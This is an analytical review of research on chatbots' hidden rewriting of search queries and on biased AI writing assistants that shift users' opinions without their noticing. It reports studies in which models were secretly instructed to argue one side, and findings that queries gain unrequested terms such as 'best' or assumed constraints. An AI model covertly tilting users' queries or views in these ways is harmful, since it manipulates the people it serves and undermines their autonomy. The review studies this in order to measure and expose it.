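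Chatbots shorten prompts a great deal when they turn them into search queries. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The queries were still longer than the two to four terms people typically type into a search engine. A short query has to leave something out, although the contents of a long prompt can be split across several queries. The researchers traced where the words in the queries came from, but did not report which parts of the prompts were left out. For our would-be vegan, losing "given that I have been anaemic before" would matter much more than losing "thanks in advance".

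### Whose words are they?

The study also suggests that chatbots mostly condense what people have said and add context from earlier in the chat, rather than replacing people's questions with their own. In the first round of searches, about 30% of the terms came from the latest prompt and 80% from the conversation history. These add up to more than 100%, presumably because a term can appear in both. Only a small share came from the model's own knowledge.

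This evidence deserves a lot of weight because it comes from real conversations and covers the rewriting step, which users can't see. It also fits the benign explanation that rewriting saves users from repeating details, such as the anaemia they mentioned ten minutes earlier.

Still, it doesn't settle the matter. If the conversation history includes the chatbot's earlier replies, some of those words came from the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot suggested a 7-day vegan meal plan, the person said "sure", and the chatbot then searched for "7-day vegan meal plan". Every word of the query would have come from the conversation, even though the person had only agreed to the suggestion. The reported shares don't separate the person's words from the chatbot's.

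The pattern also varied between chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude relied mainly on the conversation history, while Grok drew about equally on the latest prompt, the history and its own knowledge. In later rounds, Grok also took a meaningful share of new terms from earlier search results, but ChatGPT and Claude took few. The researchers left DeepSeek out of this analysis because its records lacked the text of its queries. They acknowledge that they can't perfectly distinguish words that came from a model's own knowledge from words in the text it had just processed.

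Even one added word can greatly change the meaning of a search. In "vegan diet anaemia risks", the first three words could come from the user, and adding "risks" would tilt the search towards one side of the question. Peec, a company that sells marketing analysis, reports that ChatGPT adds brand names and words such as "best", "top" and "reviews" to its searches. This is a commercial claim and unconfirmed, but researchers with donated logs could check it. They could look for "best" in particular, because it can turn a question about whether to buy something into one about which to buy.

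### Searches that become more specific

When a chatbot searches repeatedly, its queries tend to become more specific. Amani and colleagues had a language model rate each query from 1 to 5 on how precisely it identified a time, a place and a thing. On the scale for things, "laptop" scores 1, "Dell laptop" 3 and "Dell XPS 15" 4. Specificity rose on all three scales over successive searches. On 30 queries that people also rated, the model's ratings agreed with theirs at least 90% of the time.

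The scoring may make this trend look more one-sided than it is. The researchers compared each query with the next and scored a rise in specificity as 1, and either a fall or no change as 0. The average therefore can't show how often chatbots broadened a search that had become too narrow.

Adding detail to a query can help, as when someone asks about the weather this weekend and the system searches with the right date and town. In other cases the detail is a guess. The researchers' instructions for classifying rewrites include an invented example in which someone asks for the best laptops for programming. The system searches for "best laptops for programmers", then for "best lightweight laptops for programming students", and then for a particular MacBook. Under the instructions, "lightweight" and "students" count as constraints that better specify what the person needs, but the person never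 mentioned being a student or carrying the laptop around.

Query rewriting has the same measurement problem as autocomplete, where datasets treat whatever query a person sent as the one they intended. A more detailed rewrite counts as better even if the user didn't ask for the details. A useful measure would separate details that came from the user, such as their town, from details the system assumed.

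### Does rewriting find better pages?

Most research on rewriting tests whether it helps a search engine find relevant pages. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on nine test collections, each with a set of questions and a record of which documents are relevant to them. The researchers scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit when the most relevant ones were near the top.

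The benefit depended heavily on the search engine. With BM25, a standard method that matches words, adding a made-up answer to the query improved results on all nine collections and raised the score on one web-search collection from 0.506 to 0.687. With SPLADE, which already adds related terms to queries, the score on the same web-search collection fell from 0.731 to 0.700, and results got worse on seven of the nine collections. With BGE, which compares meanings as HyDE does, the web-search score rose slightly, from 0.702 to 0.728.

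A company can't assume that query rewriting will help its search engine just because it helped a different one in a paper. Adding words to a query can also make results worse when the question is already hard. On a collection of difficult web queries, one method that gathers keywords from ten separate instructions lowered BM25's score from 0.285 to 0.270, probably because some of the keywords were off topic.

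Rewriting can also change which of several relevant pages comes first. Many search models rank pages higher if they are short, repeat the query's words or give the answer early, even when a longer page contains the same fact. Goyal and colleagues found that simple paraphrasing reduced their measure of these preferences by 54%, more than any other method they tried. But paraphrasing barely helped when they paired a page containing the answer with a decoy that had all the favoured features but no answer. The three search models they reported ranked the right page higher at most 2% of the time with the original question and at most 3.6% with the paraphrase. Using made-up passages raised one model's rate to 20% and left the others at 4% or below. They concluded that paraphrasing had mostly made the scores noisier, which hid the preferences without removing them.

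Some successful rewrites change more than the wording. In *ReFormeR*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify ten patterns in 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries, where each rewrite had put a known relevant passage first. The patterns included "clarify intent", "generalization", "contextual restriction" and "conceptual shift". Clarifying intent sounds like what a good librarian does, but a conceptual shift could produce a different question. The team's system adds its rewrite to the original query, so the person's words still have some influence on the results.

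These tests improve on the usual tests of autocomplete by judging results against the original question, so a rewrite that changes the subject should lose points. But they only measure whether a page is relevant, and a page on the dangers of vegan diets is relevant to "is a vegan diet healthy?". A system could return ten such pages and get a perfect score, so these tests will mostly fail to detect rewriting that tilts results towards one side.

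### A randomised test in image generation

In the clearest experiment on hidden rewriting, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*) studied DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that is now several years old. By default, its programming interface sent each prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it, usually adding detail, before the image model received it.

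In December 2023, the researchers asked people to reproduce a target image as closely as they could, making at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned the 1,893 participants in the final sample to the older DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with an instruction not to change prompts. None of the participants knew that the system might rewrite their prompts. The researchers used another model to score how similar each image was to the target.

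DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 on the similarity scale without the usual hidden rewriting, but only 0.0069 higher with it. The rewriting therefore removed 58% of the benefit of the better model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). In rewriting prompts, GPT-4 often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't fit the target.

The 58% reduction is a small effect in absolute terms. The full advantage of DALL-E 3 was about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced it by roughly 0.11. A cleaner comparison might have found a larger effect, because the system still rewrote some prompts in the comparison group despite the instruction to leave them alone.

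The participants had unusually good conditions for correcting the system. They could see the target and each result side by side, they had many attempts, and the best performers earned a bonus. They still did worse on average than people whose prompts mostly went through unchanged. Someone who asks a chatbot about veganism has no target answer to compare with, so they would probably find it harder to notice that the system had changed their question.

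In mid-2025, the same researchers ran a second experiment in which people designed logos from short briefs, with 1,857 participants in the final sample. Unlike in the first experiment, rewriting slightly improved the results. A brief for a brewery leaves a lot open, so extra detail from GPT-4 can help. But another language model judged the logos, and its judgments may not match a client's taste.

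The experiments suggest that hidden rewriting is most likely to hurt when a person knows exactly what they want and the system rewrites the request toward a different result. It can help when the person has only a rough idea. Someone who asks a chatbot for the iron content of lentils has a fixed target, while someone who asks whether to go vegan may welcome added detail. However, rewriting could also most easily shape the later questions of someone who is still undecided.

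### How to test the effect on beliefs

Hardly any studies test whether hidden rewriting changes what people believe. Amani and colleagues explicitly left trust, persuasion and behaviour out of their work, the retrieval studies had no users, and Jahani and colleagues measured images rather than beliefs. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Leung and Urminsky secretly replaced the results of people's own searches with results on benefits or risks. This amounts to an extreme hidden rewrite, chosen to push people in a known direction. It shows that hidden rewriting could change beliefs, but not whether the rewriting in real products does.

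To find out, researchers could recruit people with a real question they haven't settled, record what they believe, and let them ask a chatbot in their own words. For a random half, the chatbot would search with its usual rewritten queries. For the other half, it would search with the original words or, if the message is too long, a shortened version that adds nothing. Both groups would use the same model, search engine and number of pages. Otherwise the group with rewritten queries could be better informed just because the model had read more. The search engine matters too, since Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results and were absent from Claude's.

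Comparing the average belief in each group would not be enough, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. The system should therefore rewrite everyone's queries but search with the rewrites for only half of the people. Raters who don't know which group a person was in could judge whether each rewrite changed the question, and in which direction. Researchers could then test whether people's beliefs moved in that direction more often when the system used the rewrite.

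This would also make the experiment much more sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. Suppose rewriting changes the question for one person in five and shifts the beliefs of those people by half a standard deviation, all in the same direction. The average difference is then 0.1, and the experiment needs about 1,600 people per group. If the researchers can pick out the affected questions beforehand, the difference among those people is 0.5, and 64 per group would do. The one in five is again an invented figure, but the donated conversations could supply a real one if researchers compared each prompt with the queries it produced.

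A change in belief would not prove that rewriting had done harm, since the new belief might be better supported. The experiment should therefore include some questions with well-established answers and ask people afterwards whether the chatbot had dealt with what they wanted to know. A third group could see and edit the rewritten queries before the search. If they often restored a detail such as their anaemia, or deleted a word such as "best", their edits would show which changes people reject when they can see them.

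## Opinion change after writing with a biased assistant

To test whether biased writing assistants change opinions, researchers randomly assign people to write with or without an AI that favours one side of an issue, then ask everyone for their opinion. On average, people who wrote with the AI end up modestly closer to its side, and most of them don't think it influenced them. Researchers have not yet run this kind of experiment on hidden query rewriting.

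Participants use an online text editor to answer a question, such as whether social media is good for society. When they pause, the software sends their text to a language model with a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The model's continuation appears at the cursor, and they can accept it or keep typing. Afterwards they fill in a survey that includes a question on the topic. The attitude shift is the difference between their survey answers and those of people who wrote without the assistant.

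Suppose the would-be vegan has typed "I've been thinking about going vegan, and". An ordinary assistant could continue with a reason for or against it, while an opinionated assistant would keep offering reasons on one side, either for it, such as the climate, or against it, such as the risk of anaemia.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from three experiments by overlapping teams.

| | 2023 | 2026, first | 2026, second |
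|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Social media | Standardised testing | Death penalty, felon voting, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Extra comparison | An assistant for each side | The arguments as a static list | A warning before or a debrief after |

### The social media experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. They chose the topic because people have mixed views on it but are willing to think it over. Of the participants, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that argued social media was good, and 491 had one that argued it was bad.

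A suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear, letter by letter, about 1.5 seconds after a person stopped typing. The person could accept it one word at a time or ask for another.

To make GPT-3's suggestions favor one side, the researchers placed a hidden line before the person's text, instructing the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When someone argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions did too, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the person's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, as did 62% of suggestions that completed a sentence the person had already begun.

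A separate group of 500 judges then marked each sentence in the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People without an assistant argued that it was bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. The paper reports that people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side. This comparison comes from a logistic regression, which normally gives ratios of odds, not of percentages. If these are odds ratios, the favourable assistant raised the share of positive sentences from 28% to about 44%, not to the 57% that a ratio of percentages would imply.

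Later in the survey, the researchers asked, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The paper also gives the shift in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\bar{y}_{\text{assistant}}-\bar{y}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is a group's average answer and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The shift was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 in the other direction for the critical one, so the two groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Both groups had an assistant, so having help with writing can't alone explain the gap.

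The effect on the posts was more than twice as large, at 0.5 standard deviations. The posts were more one-sided than the opinions people later reported, so a researcher who judged people's beliefs from their posts would overestimate how far those beliefs had moved.

One reason might be that people paid for a short task want to finish it. The posts of people who took less than 160 seconds leaned 0.38 points towards the assistant's side, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't fully explain it. That seems right, although accepting suggestions also makes writing faster, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra effect came from haste.

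On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, accepted 11.5% in full from the assistant, and combined their own words with its suggestions in the rest. About one in four accepted no suggestions.

### New topics and a measurement beforehand

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran the two later experiments, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They preregistered both, recording their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Four of the six authors had also worked on the 2023 study, so the experiments extend that work but are not an independent replication.

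In the first experiment, everyone wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. The assistant suggested about 24 words at a time, always in favour of testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The survey mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who had used the assistant were, on average, almost half a point closer to its position than the control group. A half-point difference could mean that half of them moved one step, or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other.

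To compare this with the 2023 result, we would need to know the standard deviation of the answers. If it was 1.2 points, an invented but reasonable figure, the shift was about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect for social media. The topic, the model and the suggestions all differed, so any of them could explain a larger effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about one of four topics. The assistant took a liberal position on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and a conservative one on fracking and voting by felons. In Science News' example, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it is cruel and unusual punishment.

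With an earlier measurement, researchers can subtract any change that would have happened without the assistant:

$$\text{shift}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{assistant}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

People with the assistant moved towards its position, and the control group showed no such shift, so the act of writing about a subject doesn't explain the change. A general drift to the left or right doesn't explain it either, because the assistant leaned left on two topics and right on two. But the assistant took only one side of each topic. It argued against the death penalty, for example, and the experiment didn't test whether it could have moved people equally far in favour.

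The writing also shifted, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Senior author Mor Naaman said in a Cornell University release, carried by Neuroscience News as *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that the suggestions shifted attitudes across topics and political leanings.

### What people noticed

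About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

In the 2023 experiment, people were more likely to notice the assistant's bias when it went against their own views. Thirty percent of people whose views it opposed said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with only 10% of those whose views it supported. People also tended to consider the assistant knowledgeable. Even when it contradicted them, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

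These answers are weaker evidence than they seem that participants were unaware of the assistant's bias. The survey asked about "reasonable" and "balanced" together, but a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. Someone who agrees that social media spreads false news may well call that suggestion reasonable, even if the assistant never mentions a benefit of social media.

Someone who denies that the assistant influenced them may be right. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who said yes by 10 points. If only 10 people in 100 changed their answer, the other 90 could truthfully say that the assistant had made no difference to theirs. The average shows that the assistant influenced the group, but not which people were wrong to deny it.

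Jakesch and colleagues also waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. Even these recalled opinions leaned slightly towards the assistant's view, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, which would make a change harder for them to notice. It also means the researchers sorted people somewhat imperfectly into those who agreed with the assistant and those who did not.

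### The same arguments as a list

In the first 2026 experiment, a third group wrote without an interactive assistant but first read a list of AI-generated arguments for standardised testing. Their attitudes moved less than those of people who saw suggestions as they wrote.

This comparison is important because an assistant that favours testing also gives people information about testing. If the information alone mattered, a list should have changed opinions about as much. It didn't, so the way people encountered the arguments must have made a difference.

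The comparison can't show which part of the experience mattered. Suggestions arrive one at a time, continue the person's own sentence, and keep appearing until the essay is finished, whereas a list comes once, before the writing starts, and people can skim it. The interactive group may have paid more attention to the arguments, or remembered them better when they reached the survey, even if using the arguments in their own writing had no effect.

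Williams-Ceci and colleagues seem to have become more careful on this point. In one version of the abstract, they wrote that the comparison showed the influence was partly due to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. Their conclusion in the published version fits the evidence better. They say only that the influence is not fully explained by the suggestions making biased information easier to bring to mind.

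A stricter test would put people in pairs. One person would write with the assistant as usual, while the other would see the same suggestions next to the cursor, at the same pace, but could not insert them. A third group would see the suggestions while writing about something else. If opinions still shifted most in the first group, accepting the suggestions would itself contribute to the change. If the first two groups' opinions shifted equally and the third group's did not change, the shift would come from thinking about the suggestions while composing an argument.

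There is some evidence that a biased assistant can shift people's opinions without their accepting its suggestions. Dolan reports that the shift occurred even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none. But Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, said that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean that they shifted as a group or only that the average shift was still positive when they were included.

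People who accept nothing are also not a random sample. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If the same was true for testing, those who accepted nothing probably started out less favourable to it than the control group as a whole, and a simple comparison with the control group would underestimate how far they moved. But many of them may have ignored the suggestions entirely, and the group average would not distinguish them from people who read every word.

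### Warnings and debriefs

Telling people about the bias did not reduce the attitude shift in the second 2026 experiment, where some participants heard before writing that the assistant was biased and others heard immediately afterwards. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

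Williams-Ceci told Dolan it was surprising that the advance warning failed, because similar measures have helped against misinformation. In search experiments by Epstein's group, a warning about biased rankings also reduced the shift but did not eliminate it.

The difference may arise because a false claim gives people something specific to reject, while a biased assistant's argument for banning the death penalty may be sound. Someone who has heard that the assistant is biased may agree with the sentence it suggests and find nothing to correct. They would need to notice that the opposing argument is missing.

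A debrief comes after the essay is written, so the person would have to work out which of their reasons came from the assistant and which they would have thought of anyway, then discount the assistant's. Few people could do that reliably.

However, failing to find a reduction doesn't prove that warnings do nothing. Suppose the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly into four groups of about 274 people, with one group as a control and the other three using the assistant with no warning, a warning before or a debrief after. By the $16/d^2$ rule of thumb for sample size, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. If the full shift was 0.4, a warning that removed a quarter of it could easily go unnoticed. Measuring opinions earlier would have made the experiment more sensitive, but probably not enough to rule out a small benefit.

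So the result is good evidence against relying on a general warning, such as the notice under many chatbots that they can make mistakes, but weaker evidence about other kinds of warning. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to the biased suggestions as people write. An assistant could also show one suggestion for each side, so that people wouldn't have to imagine the missing argument themselves.

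### Why opinions might move

If the would-be vegan reports a more favourable view of veganism after writing with an assistant that favours it, there are several possible explanations. They may have read a good reason they hadn't thought of, or talked themselves into it while developing that reason on the page. They may also want their survey answer to match what they wrote, or have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

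Good arguments from an AI can change what people say they think. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes with a chatbot for three minutes each. Instructing the chatbot to argue one side moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than letting it talk naturally. The arguments and the conversation were enough to change people's answers without an essay-writing task.

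In the writing experiments, the static list is the most direct test of persuasion by content, and it suggests that content explains only part of the shift. Jakesch and colleagues also argue that they would expect opinions to change gradually over a post if the assistant had persuaded people with information, but the posts already leaned towards the assistant's view in the first sentence. This argument is less convincing because the first sentence may contain the assistant's own words, so its leaning doesn't show that the writer had already changed their mind.

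The second explanation is self-persuasion. Psychologists have long known that people can change their own attitudes by arguing for something. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees, which few students want. These students became more favourable to higher fees than students who wrote about something neutral, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found.

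The same replication weakens one popular account of why this happens. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs and may change the belief to remove the discomfort. In the classic version, this happens mainly when they feel they acted freely. But students reminded that they could refuse shifted their opinions no further than students simply told to write. If the same holds for writing assistants, an "ignore" button would neither protect people much nor strengthen the effect much by making them feel more responsible for what they wrote.

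The analogy is limited because the students knew they were arguing for a position someone else had chosen, whereas people with a writing assistant believed they were giving their own opinion, and many wrote most of the text themselves.

The third explanation, consistency, is hard to separate from the second. Someone who has just written that veganism is good for the planet may reread the sentence and conclude that they must be in favour, or may feel awkward about contradicting it a minute later. The debrief gave people a reason to disown what they had written, because they could attribute the idea to the software. If a wish to match their own text had caused the shift, some of them should then have shifted back, but the shift remained. This argument assumes that people recognised the assistant's part in their essay, and most of them didn't think it had influenced them.

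A simple version of this explanation also fits poorly with people who accepted no suggestions, because they had none of the assistant's words to be consistent with. Their own words may still have favoured the assistant's position, since Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed the 2023 session logs and found that suggestions also influenced what people wrote themselves. Measuring opinions after a delay would be a better test, because a wish to match the text should fade as people forget what they wrote, while a reason they now find convincing could last longer.

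Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to pinpoint a mechanism. Besides dissonance and the idea that people infer their attitudes from what they have written, Williams-Ceci mentioned *biased scanning*, in which one side's arguments become easier to recall after people have spent time on them. The static list should also have some of this effect, which may be why the published abstract says that accessibility doesn't fully explain the result.

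### Guessing the purpose of the study

The fourth possibility is a *demand effect*, in which participants work out the hypothesis and answer in a way that supports it. This is a reasonable worry about any study in which an AI argues for a position and participants then answer survey questions about it.

In the 2023 experiment, only about 14% of participants guessed that the research might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Among 100 people given the favourable assistant, about 14 would have guessed, and about 5 of those would have answered yes to the question about social media anyway. If the other 9 had all switched to please the researchers, the share answering yes would have risen by 9 points, compared with the actual rise of 10. A wish to please the researchers could therefore explain most of the rise only if nearly everyone who guessed had acted on it, which seems unlikely.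 However, some people may have sensed the purpose without being able to state it.

Other research suggests that demand effects are usually small. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants in 11 common tasks believed the researchers wanted. The bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is smaller than the shift of about 0.2 in the 2023 experiment but not small enough to ignore.

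Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, used designs closer to these, with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people the purpose of a study did not change its results, and paying some of them to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce a demand effect either.

The warnings test this more directly. They told people that the assistant was biased and to be careful, which made the purpose of the experiment much easier to guess. If people had been moving towards the assistant's view to be helpful, the warnings should have changed their answers, probably by making them show that they could resist, but the shift stayed about the same. This result, the unrelated survey questions and the weeks between the first and second measurement make demand the least likely of the four explanations to account for most of the effect.

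### How far the results reach

In all three experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. Jakesch and colleagues did this to find out what an assistant could do, and they expect most real assistants to be less one-sided.

The chatbot experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues suggests that the instruction given to the model matters a great deal. They picked models that already leaned one way on each topic and told some of them only to stay on the subject and behave naturally. Those models had no detectable effect on people's answers (−0.2 percentage points). The data ruled out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, but not a smaller one. An ordinary writing assistant might have more effect, because writing with suggestions at the cursor is different from chatting for three minutes. Still, the half-point shift is not a reliable estimate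 of that effect.

The trouble Jakesch and colleagues had with their first prompt suggests the same thing. Without the second instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow people who argued strongly for the other side. An assistant without instructions to take a position may therefore mostly help people say what they were already going to say. That could strengthen opinions without moving the average, and an experiment that measures only a shift in one direction would miss it.

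Deliberate bias is still a realistic concern. Two short hidden instructions were enough to produce it in 2023, and a company or government that controls an assistant could add such instructions without changing anything the user sees. Bhat and colleagues also point out that even an assistant that avoids politics has to choose which arguments and examples to offer.

The participants in the 2023 experiment were Americans on a website for paid studies, and six in ten leaned liberal. They earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and no friend or colleague would read what they wrote. Someone writing to a relative about the death penalty might think harder and reject more suggestions, but might also be tired, in a hurry and used to accepting whatever appears. The experiments don't show which matters more.

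The choice of topics also limits the results. Jakesch and colleagues avoided subjects on which people have entrenched views. The 2026 topics included some more divisive ones, such as the death penalty, and attitudes still moved. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) similarly found that people who talked with a biased chatbot moved towards its position whatever their party, although one of its experiments used unfamiliar political topics.

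All three writing experiments measured opinions shortly after the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary. In a later follow-up, 1,469 people from their experiment and its pilots received an explanation of the study, but the paper reports no second measurement of their opinions. The 2026 study measured participants' initial opinions long before the writing task, but this doesn't show whether the change lasted.

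Repeated use could make the effect larger, if people see the same lean in every email they write, or smaller, if they learn to ignore it. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That may be true of a close election, but the experiments measured opinions on issues within minutes of writing and did not measure votes. To change votes, the shift in opinion would have to last until election day, despite everything else voters hear, and affect their choice of candidate.

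The assistants were also research tools built on models that companies have since replaced several times. Newer models can write more persuasive suggestions, and Naaman notes that Gmail now offers to write whole emails, which leaves people less to write. If much of the shift comes from people persuading themselves as they write, a complete draft might change their minds less than a suggestion they have to build on, but it could change them more if the arguments themselves cause most of the shift.

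## How inline suggestions change the topics people write about

Two people with the same view of veganism can write about different topics. One might mention the climate, and the other the partner who does the cooking. An inline suggestion can affect which topics a writer brings up even if the writer's opinion stays the same. The writer has then thought about those topics and may go on to look them up.

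### Earlier experiments with phone keyboards

Researchers noticed effects on content when suggestions were still only a few words long. For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had 38 people each review four restaurants on a phone keyboard that offered three phrases at a time. The suggestions were skewed positive for two of the reviews and negative for the other two. Judges then rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones, a difference about three-quarters as large as the researchers would expect from one extra star.

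The amount of negative content didn't differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard's phrases were slightly positive on average. The star ratings people gave afterwards didn't differ significantly either, so the phrases had a clearer effect on what people wrote than on what they thought of the restaurant.

A keyboard's suggestions can be biased without anyone intending it. Before the experiment, the same team trained a keyboard on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars. Judges still found the phrases it suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 cases. The bias was weaker in the middle of a sentence. Suggestions at the start of a sentence are also the most likely to change what comes next, because writers tend to plan there.

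*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) compared writing with and without suggestions. Its 109 participants each captioned 12 pictures. With suggestions always on, captions were slightly shorter and averaged 5.6 words that the keyboard would not have predicted, against 6.7 without suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found fewer adjectives, especially colours. They guess that someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and skips "green".

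These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since both keyboards used small models that captured little of what the person was trying to say. But the 2018 paper already raised the possibility that a suggested phrase could remind people of something to write about even if they didn't use the phrase. Later researchers were able to look for this effect with stronger models.

### Reactive writing

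Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain who had just written about whether social media is good for society. Each had used an opinionated assistant like the one in the 2023 experiment. The interviewers replayed each session, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking.

In standard theories of writing, writers begin by searching their memory for something to say. Bhat and colleagues argue that inline suggestions partly replace this search with what they call *reactive writing*. Suppose the would-be vegan has typed "I've been thinking about going vegan because" and stops to think about their partner's cooking. The words "it's better for the planet" appear. The suggestion captures their attention because it is right at the cursor. They ask themselves whether they agree with it, decide that they do, and make it their own,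 perhaps by adding a line about last summer's heat. The resulting text is sincere and personal, but it leaves out their partner's cooking.

Several people described how the suggestions interrupted them. One, a trained writer, said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This writer began typing faster to stop suggestions from appearing.

People often judged suggestions by a low standard. One person accepted sentences because none contradicted what they had intended to say. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two people said that after a few sentences they trusted the assistant enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

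When people edited suggestions they had accepted, they usually kept the main idea. One participant accepted a statement that social media connects people all over the world, found it too generic, and explained it with an example from their own life. People also shortened sentences or swapped in words they used more often.

Most writers felt in full control because they could reject or delete anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. Another noticed that they had drifted from their original neutral stance but didn't mind, because they could have undone the change. They did control each sentence, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

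The interviews help explain how suggestions might influence writers, but they don't show how common the pattern is. Pausing the replay at each suggestion may also lead people to talk about the suggestions rather than ideas they had on their own. Three of the 19 participants found the assistant constantly intrusive and resisted it. Bhat and colleagues therefore turned to the session logs from the 2023 experiment.

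### A third of the text, a fraction of the time

The analysis covered 1,291 sessions, excluding incomplete and unusual ones. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. The median person accepted a quarter of their words from the assistant and saved about 10% of their time.

Bhat and colleagues take this as a sign that people spent time reading and judging suggestions. The comparison exaggerates the point a little, because typing is only part of writing and accepting 31% of the words shouldn't be expected to save 31% of the time.

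Their other measurement is more convincing. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session, and they appeared only when the person had stopped typing. People without an assistant also stop to think, so the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds in those sessions. The difference of about 40 seconds is a reasonable estimate of how much suggestions lengthened people's pauses. It doesn't show whether people with an assistant spent the other 72 seconds reading suggestions or ignoring them and thinking.

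### Suggested topics in people's own words

To find out whether suggestions affected what people wrote about, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness, and addiction and distraction. They checked samples of the labels for plausibility but report no accuracy rate. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the text in people's essays. The figure for text that people typed themselves was 7.5%.

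Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. For text they typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

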